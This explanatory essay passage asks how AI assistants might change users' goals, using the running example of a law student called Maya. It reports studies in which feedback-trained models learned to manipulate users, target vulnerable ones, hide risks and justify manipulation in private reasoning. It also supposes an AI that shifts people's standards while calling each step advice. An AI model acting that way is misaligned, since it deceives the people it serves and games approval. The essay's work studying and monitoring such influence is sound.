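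One option is to require **indifference to the outcome**. The AI would give Maya the relevant information and have no preference about what she ended up wanting. This matches most people's sense of the difference between an adviser and a salesman. Byrnes objects that nobody can explain something difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices confusion and tries another explanation, which steers the listener's beliefs. Because desires depend on beliefs, it steers the listener's desires too.

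One reply to Byrnes is that the assistant could aim for Maya to understand the evidence fully, but not for her to reach any particular conclusion. It would explain the failure rate, the resits and the refund deadline until she understood them, and then stop, whatever she decided. This answers most of his objection, but the assistant could still steer her towards a conclusion by choosing which evidence to explain.

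Another reply is to test for that kind of pushing by checking whether the result depends on the listener. If the assistant is advising Maya, we would expect her plan to differ depending on whether she fears the exam, is exhausted or has lost interest. If she would leave the course in all three cases, the assistant is probably steering her. The test isn't conclusive, because good advice sometimes leads everyone to the same choice, just as anyone who learns that the glass contains petrol will put it down.

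One approach is to judge how a person's values change, whatever values they end up with. Nora Ammann calls the question of which ways are acceptable the problem of *legitimate value change*. Abram Demski's post *Legitimate Deliberation* approaches it through the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that people should endorse their own future opinions. Demski accepts that this is too strong, since people shouldn't defer to their future selves about things they will have forgotten, or to opinions they will form when drunk, dreaming or exhausted.

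In his reply to Byrnes, Demski calls a process of change legitimate if the person would trust the opinions it produces. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that way of acquiring a desire. By the same standard, Maya might trust a decision to leave that she made after a term of classes, but not one she made late at night after a hard day at work.

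Demski admits that what makes a process legitimate is still a big question, and he expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person will be happy to have been brainwashed, so people have to judge a process before they go through it. But they can also misjudge it beforehand. Some agree to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them, while the woman whose family kept her out of school might refuse an education that she would later value.

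Another proposal, which one reply attributes to the Alignment Research Center, would consult the person's future selves without giving each of them a veto. The AI would take an action only if the selves resulting from all its possible actions approved of it on the whole. Suppose an irresistible advertisement would make Maya want a world full of paperclips. The version of Maya who saw it would approve, but the versions who didn't would be appalled, so the AI wouldn't show it to her. The result depends on how much weight each possible action gets, and nobody has a neutral way to set the weights.

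### Byrnes's argument about free will

Byrnes suspects that these definitions keep failing because the ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. In his account, people see one another as uncaused sources of action. When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict each movement of their hand, but we can predict that the coffee will reach their mouth. We explain this by saying that they want the coffee, and we treat the wanting as needing no further explanation.

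On this account, manipulation means that we explain a person's action by tracing it to someone else's will and stopping there. If a man presses a button because a stranger lied to him about what it does, we attribute the act to the stranger and treat the man as an instrument. Byrnes adds that the choice of word also depends on whether people like the result, so they call an influence they welcome "counsel" rather than "manipulation".

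He argues that the picture is false because every desire has causes, including biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better an AI models someone, the less its model will contain anything like an uncaused will. The assistant might predict that Maya will stay if it mentions the resits first and leave if it mentions the fees first. It then couldn't present the facts without, in effect, picking her decision, so a rule against interfering with her free will would give it little guidance.

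Byrnes also worries about what happens when such a rule competes with another goal. People who are good at changing others' desires tend to call this inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted a particular outcome, but also wanted not to manipulate anyone, might gradually shift people's standards while classing each step as helpful advice. He isn't certain that this would happen. His current guess is only that manipulation, empowerment and related ideas have no precise definition that would be useful for AI safety.

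### Replies to Byrnes

Several people replied that the distinction doesn't need free will. One reply defines deception using only beliefs and preferences. A deceives B when A says something false or incomplete, which predictably gives B a false belief, and B acts on it in a way that serves A. Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to show that a precise definition might not exist, and that his case rested on the failure of the particular proposals. The reply's definition works well for lies and half-truths, but it doesn't cover an AI that changes what Maya wants without giving her a false belief.

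Another reply is that a choice is free when the most important part of its explanation is the person's own psychology, not someone else's scheming. This allows desires to have causes. It also suggests an answer to the problem of the resits and the fees. Even if the assistant can predict the effect of each order, it would be scheming only if it chose one because it would make her leave, not if it chose one because it was easiest to follow. But this is the indifference proposal again, so the assistant would still have to explain things well without aiming at a decision.

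John Wentworth argues indirectly that a precise definition exists. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could gain by taking over the others, the whole system would fail, so any successful intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks people keep the larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a piece of it, although Wentworth points out that they often lose sight of it. Wentworth acknowledges that his argument, even if correct, doesn't show what the definition is.

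The most practical reply is that people can distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence well enough, even though there is no sharp line between them. Maya could tell her assistant not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report anything she might consider borderline. It might then report that it had been mentioning the piano often, and she could tell it to stop. This would probably work for an assistant whose main aim was to follow her instructions.

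A critic in the same discussion thinks it would fail for an AI that also wanted a particular result. Such an AI could steer the conversation so that she never asked the awkward question, or look for ways to manipulate her that she wouldn't recognise as manipulation. She might approve of every step, even though the whole sequence would have horrified her if someone had described it at the start.

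## Proposing a change of goal and monitoring its effects

The examples of Bob, Derek and Diana show that an AI could gain by changing what people want, but they don't show that any AI does this. Evidence about real systems comes from records of people's conversations and from experiments that train models on users' approval.

### Signs of influence in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Of the three, a distorted value judgement is the closest to a changed goal. It can happen when someone lets the AI decide a moral question for them. For example, some users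 asked whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict and told them to leave without asking what they wanted from the relationship.

Language models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated everything mild would fail only on the severe cases.

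| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | None found |
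| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

The potential for distortion isn't evidence that anyone's values changed. If Maya asked whether it would be wrong to give up law and accepted the answer, the classifier could flag the conversation even if she already held that view. Finding no actual cases is also weak evidence that none occurred, because the method examines one conversation at a time and relies largely on the user expressing regret in it. If an assistant talked Maya out of law and she was pleased, the transcript might contain nothing to flag.

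People seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions. The share of thumbs-up was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated more careful replies.

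An assistant trained on such ratings might learn to give verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, which scores possible replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies. The replies it picked did this about as often as replies picked at random, so the preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

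### Models that learn whom to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and a training step then made the replies they approved of more likely. The model was almost entirely harmless at first but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

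In the test closest to changing a goal, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers designed these users to enjoy the experience and then rate the model more highly, a setup they admit is unrealistic. In another test, users already wanted to do something harmful and the model learned to encourage them, which is closer to flattery than to changing what they want.

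The most worrying result comes from the therapy conversations, where the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and gave them harmful encouragement, but behaved well with nearly everyone else. The harm would therefore barely change an average over all users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce it, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests. Another method used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the original model from lying about failed travel bookings, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Maya's assistant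 would be doing much the same if it kept mentioning how hard the exam is.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified manipulation as good for the user. So if an assistant reasons that a change was in Maya's interest, a designer shouldn't treat that reasoning as evidence that it was.

No real people took part, and the models were small and dated from 2024. Later work supports parts of the argument. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion affected users' behaviour most, that effects persisted a week later, and that people recovered less after repeated exposure. However, it studied compliance and trust, and a week is too short to tell whether someone has given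 up a career. None of these studies follows a real person from an assistant's training to a change in that person's long-term goals.

### How an inference can make itself true

An assistant can also change Maya's goal without any incentive to do so, by telling her what it has inferred:

1. The assistant concludes from six evenings at the piano that she has lost interest in the law, and says so.
2. Maya has mixed feelings about the course. She would normally blame her reluctance on a long day at work, but now she takes it as a sign that she has lost interest.
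3. She studies less the following week.
4. The assistant counts the missed evenings as confirmation.

Suppose the assistant starts with the lenient model's 43% probability that Maya no longer wants to qualify. It expects 60% of students who have lost interest to skip the next week's work, and 20% of those who still want to qualify. If Maya skips the week, the probability rises to 69%. But if hearing the assistant's remark raises that 20% to 50%, the probability should rise only to 47%, because both groups then skip almost equally often.

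If Maya later decides that she has lost interest, the assistant will have caused the loss of interest it claimed to detect, and its predictions will look accurate. Testing an estimate against future behaviour therefore works only if the person doesn't learn the estimate, or if the designer has measured how people behave after hearing it.

### Experiments with false heartbeats

Experiments with false heartbeats test whether people reinterpret their feelings in this way. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed men pictures of semi-nude women while playing a recording that he said was their own heartbeat. According to *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, the men reported most lust when the heartbeat sped up, less when it slowed down and least when it stayed the same. Botto and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same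 order. Stern and colleagues also got the highest ratings with a faster heartbeat, but the lowest with a slower one.

A false explanation can also calm people down. *A Bayesian Drift-Diffusion Model of Schachter-Singer's Two Factor Theory of Emotion* (2024) describes a 1969 experiment in which Ross and colleagues had 40 people listen to a loud noise while expecting an electric shock. The researchers told half of them that the noise would cause trembling and palpitations, which are really symptoms of fear. Those people seemed less afraid of the shock, because they spent less of their time on a puzzle that would prevent it and more on one that would earn them money.

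Other results are weaker or negative. *Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI* reports that neutral faces seem more emotionally intense when people hear a falsely raised heart rate, but some experiments of this kind are tiny, such as *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI*, which had 12 participants. In *Probing the Interoceptive Network by Listening to Heartbeats*, faster heartbeats made people feel more aroused but had no significant effect on their anxiety or on how pleasant their feelings were. *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* used pulses on the wrist and found no average effect on how people rated emotional faces. Only a finer analysis, done after that main comparison, showed an effect that developed with exposure. In *Error-related cardiac response as information for visibility judgements*,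 hearing someone else's heartbeat didn't change how accurately people judged what they saw, or how clearly they said they saw it.

A large replication failed to support related research suggesting that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in their mouth in a way that forces a smile. *Kinds of Replication* describes the replication's 17 experiments with 1,894 people, which together showed an effect size of only 0.03. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* proposes that the social setting could explain the difference, since participants in the replication were filmed and had less contact with the experimenter. The failure is a reason to be cautious about small, old studies of how the body affects emotion, though it doesn't refute the heartbeat results.

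Feedback can also change the signal it is meant to report. *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency* found that false heartbeats changed both people's actual heart rate as they waited for a painful shock and how painful the shock felt. Even accurate feedback may do this. In *Resonating Experiences of Self and Others enabled by a Tangible Somaesthetic Design* (2020), people held a device that reproduced their real heartbeat, and 13 participants said that feeling it speed up could make someone nervous.

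There is less direct evidence about algorithms that tell people what they feel or want. Sapkota and colleagues cite several studies in which AI descriptions of people's values and identity influenced how those people saw themselves, even when the descriptions were incomplete or flattering. In *Differential activation patterns in the same brain region* (2016), people tried to enlarge a disk on a screen without knowing that its size depended on their brain activity. The training made one group of 12 people like certain faces more and another group of 12 like them less. After the researchers explained the experiment, participants did no better than chance at guessing which group they had been in.

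Together, these experiments make it plausible that hearing her heart rate reading could make Maya feel more agitated, and that she might then blame the exam. They don't show that it could change her mind about becoming a lawyer. Since her heart rate barely changes the assistant's estimate and hearing about it could unsettle her, the assistant would do better to leave it out of its estimate and its message.

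### Whether serving intentions narrows them

Mitelut and colleagues think the danger is much more general. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's intentions have outside causes, and an AI that advises someone every day becomes one of them.
2. A system that tries to fulfil people's intentions can do so more easily if they have fewer of them and those are predictable.
3. People can't rely on noticing the loss, because they can feel in control of a choice that something else has caused.
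4. So repeated help will tend to narrow what people intend, even if the AI is truthful, never coerces anyone and doesn't seek power.

They illustrate this with simple simulations of an AI that recommends actions and learns by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts its estimate of each option's value after every experience. They report that biases arising from chance can grow, and that an AI able to affect simulated people's values can change them drastically even if its influence is 10 to 100 times weaker than others.

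A simpler model, not taken from their paper, shows how chance could do this. Suppose Maya has no preference between studying and playing the piano. The assistant starts with one past evening of each, suggests each activity in proportion to its share of past evenings, and updates the record after every choice. If she always follows its suggestion, her long-run share of piano evenings is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The assistant was truthful and learned only from her choices, but the first few evenings may have set the pattern for the year. If she ignores the suggestion half the time and tosses a coin instead, her share settles at 50%.

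A weak influence can also outweigh stronger ones if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose other events raise or lower Maya's interest in the law by 10 points a day at random, while the assistant's remarks lower it by 1 point a day. After 100 days, the random changes will have moved her interest about 100 points up or down, and the assistant will have lowered it by 100. If the other influences are 100 times as strong as the assistant's, the assistant needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to match them. But if her interest recovers 5% of any lost ground each day, the assistant's effect never exceeds 20 points, which is less than her ordinary ups and downs.

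The warning that small, repeated influences can add up therefore doesn't depend on the details of the simulation, but the conclusion that helpful AI systems will converge on narrowing people's goals requires much more to be true. The AI has to be able to affect people's values, which the simulation assumes, and its influence has to keep pushing those values in the same direction without friends, habits or second thoughts cancelling it out. Carroll and colleagues' results also suggest that an objective rewards changing someone only under particular conditions, such as when the change makes that person sufficiently easier to please.

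Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to measure their effect on people's long-term agency separately from how well they fulfil intentions, and to count any loss of agency as a harm. They say that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to make this judgement. But an assistant that decided which of Maya's intentions were bad for her agency would have a new reason to override her. They also suggest a fixed limit on how much an AI may influence values, which avoids this problem but requires a way to measure influence.

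*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and change them later. On this view, Maya could lose control without the assistant gaining any, for example if she got used to giving up a goal whenever the assistant reported a bad week. A designer could check whether she still sets and revises goals that the assistant didn't suggest.

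### A procedure for proposing a change

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a pattern called "branch and compare goals". The system goes on pursuing the goal the person has authorised while they explore alternatives separately, and nothing they say while exploring changes what the system does. For Maya's assistant, the full procedure could be:

1. **Show the evidence and the rival explanations.** The assistant tells Maya that it has recorded four study evenings out of ten and can't see any work she does on paper. It says that she might be worried, tired or less interested, or that the record might be misleading. It doesn't tell her which explanation it favours, because she might adopt it.
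2. **Keep the authorised goal in force.** It goes on protecting her evenings while she thinks. If it started letting invitations through, she would have less time to study, and the change would seem to confirm its suspicion.
3. **Compare the alternatives in more than one way.** Zhu and colleagues warn that the choice and presentation of options can shape what people prefer. The assistant could describe a slower timetable both as an extra year of study and as three free evenings a week.
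4. **Let her reject every option.** She can also reject the idea that anything is wrong. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the assistant shouldn't keep raising the subject until she gives in.
5. **Record who began the change.** The record says whether Maya or the assistant raised the subject, what she had seen by then, and her reasons in her own words. Edelman and colleagues distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. The result can look the same in both cases, so this history may be the only way to tell them apart.
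6. **Get separate permission to act.** "I'm not sure I want to be a lawyer" changes the estimate. Only an instruction to withdraw her authorises the assistant to withdraw her.
7. **Allow her to reverse it.** The assistant keeps her old settings so that she can restore them, and tells her before she decides which steps she can't undo, such as giving up her place after the refund deadline.

Proposing a change of goal and monitoring its effects is a lot of work for a small decision. Zhu and colleagues accept that asking directly is simpler when goals are stable, and that a system can adapt at once when a choice is minor and easy to reverse. They illustrate their pattern with hypothetical cases and haven't tested it with people.

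### Monitoring for influence

Even a careful procedure could push people towards leaving, so the designer has to check what happens to those who go through it:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group that gets no proposal | Whether proposals change how many people leave | Which people changed, and whether the change was good for them |
| Judgements before and after | How each person's stated goal moved | Whether it would have moved anyway |
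| Follow-up months later | Whether the change lasted | People who don't reply, and people who approve because the system changed them |
| Regret | Changes that people come to disown | Influence that people never notice or are glad of |

A comparison group is the best way to separate the assistant's influence from the ordinary drift in people's goals. Suppose a designer randomly assigns 1,000 students to receive proposals and 1,000 to receive none. After a term, 140 students in the first group have left, compared with 100 in the second. The proposals probably caused a net increase of about 40 departures, but they could have done so by causing 60 students to leave and 20 others to stay. If they had caused 60 to leave and 60 others to stay, the two totals would match and the comparison would show no effect.

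Harm to a small minority is also hard to detect. If 2% of the 1,000 students are easily led and the assistant talks half of them into leaving, that adds 10 departures. Chance alone would produce a gap of 13 or more between two identical groups about a third of the time. The designer would need nearly 15,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. It is therefore worth reporting results separately for people who may be easier to influence, and reading samples of what the assistant said to them.

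*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. Both measures are useful here, because an assistant that manipulates clumsily might change nobody's goals now but still be dangerous once it improves.

Judgements before and after show who changed and in which direction. The first should include which kinds of influence Maya would accept, because she may judge them differently after they have worked. But the initial questions could make her doubt the course, so some people in each group shouldn't get them. Her later answer could also change because she has learned what the assistant expects, even if what she wants hasn't changed. *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*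 makes a similar point about perception: no measure can establish with certainty that people's experience has changed, rather than just how they report it. Asking Maya whether the assistant influenced her isn't enough, because the people in the disk experiment couldn't tell which way their preferences had moved.

A later follow-up can detect changes that fade, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't. Suppose 140 students left their course and 70 of them reply a year later. If 60 say they are glad they left, they make up 86% of those who replied but only 43% of those who left. The designer should also ask the students who stayed, since an assistant can talk someone into staying on a course they would have been happier to leave.

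Regret is easy to understand, but users who have been misled may not feel it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them. A low rate of regret could therefore mean that an assistant gives good advice or that it is very persuasive. To tell which, the designer would have to compare the rate with the other measures. The designer would also have to decide in advance what results would be bad enough to stop the proposals.

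### What Maya's assistant does

After ten evenings, the assistant puts the probability that Maya wants to qualify at 57%. It keeps declining invitations and doesn't tell her that she seems to have lost interest. On Saturday morning, when she is probably less tired than after work, it tells her the rules on resits, the refund date and the option of a slower timetable. It then asks what would help most: more certainty about what happens if she fails, fewer hours of study each week, or a way to leave the course. It adds that the answer may be something else or nothing, and that it will keep her evenings free unless she says otherwise.

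Each of the three suggestions would appeal mainly to people with one of the three explanations. Suppose that 70% of people choose the one that fits their situation, 10% choose each of the other two, and 10% answer "something else" or "nothing":

| Her answer | Fears the exam | Exhausted | No longer wants to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| More certainty about failing | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| Fewer hours of study | 16% | 66% | 19% |
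| A way to leave | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Something else, or nothing | 36% | 21% | 43% |

If she asks for more certainty, the assistant goes through the resit rules with her and offers a practice paper. It predicts that she will study more over the next two weeks. If she doesn't, it becomes less confident that fear was the explanation.

If she asks for fewer hours, the AI compares the slower timetable with her current one, including the cost and the later qualification date. It changes her enrolment only if she tells it to. In the meantime, it could offer to decline some of her other commitments so she has an evening to rest.

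If she asks for a way to leave, the assistant doesn't withdraw her yet, because she may only want to know that she could leave. It explains what she would get back and what she would lose, and asks whether she wants to withdraw, postpone or carry on. If she chooses to withdraw, the assistant withdraws her and records that it raised the subject. It asks her after a month and again after a year whether she stands by the decision. If she regrets it, the assistant helps her re-enrol where possible, and the designer counts her regret against the procedure.

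If she says "nothing", the assistant carries on as before and doesn't mention the subject again until she does or the deadline to pay for next year approaches. If she says "something else", it asks what. She might explain that she studies from a printed textbook on the train every morning and likes to end the day with music. The assistant should then delete its suspicion and ask whether she would like some of her evenings back.
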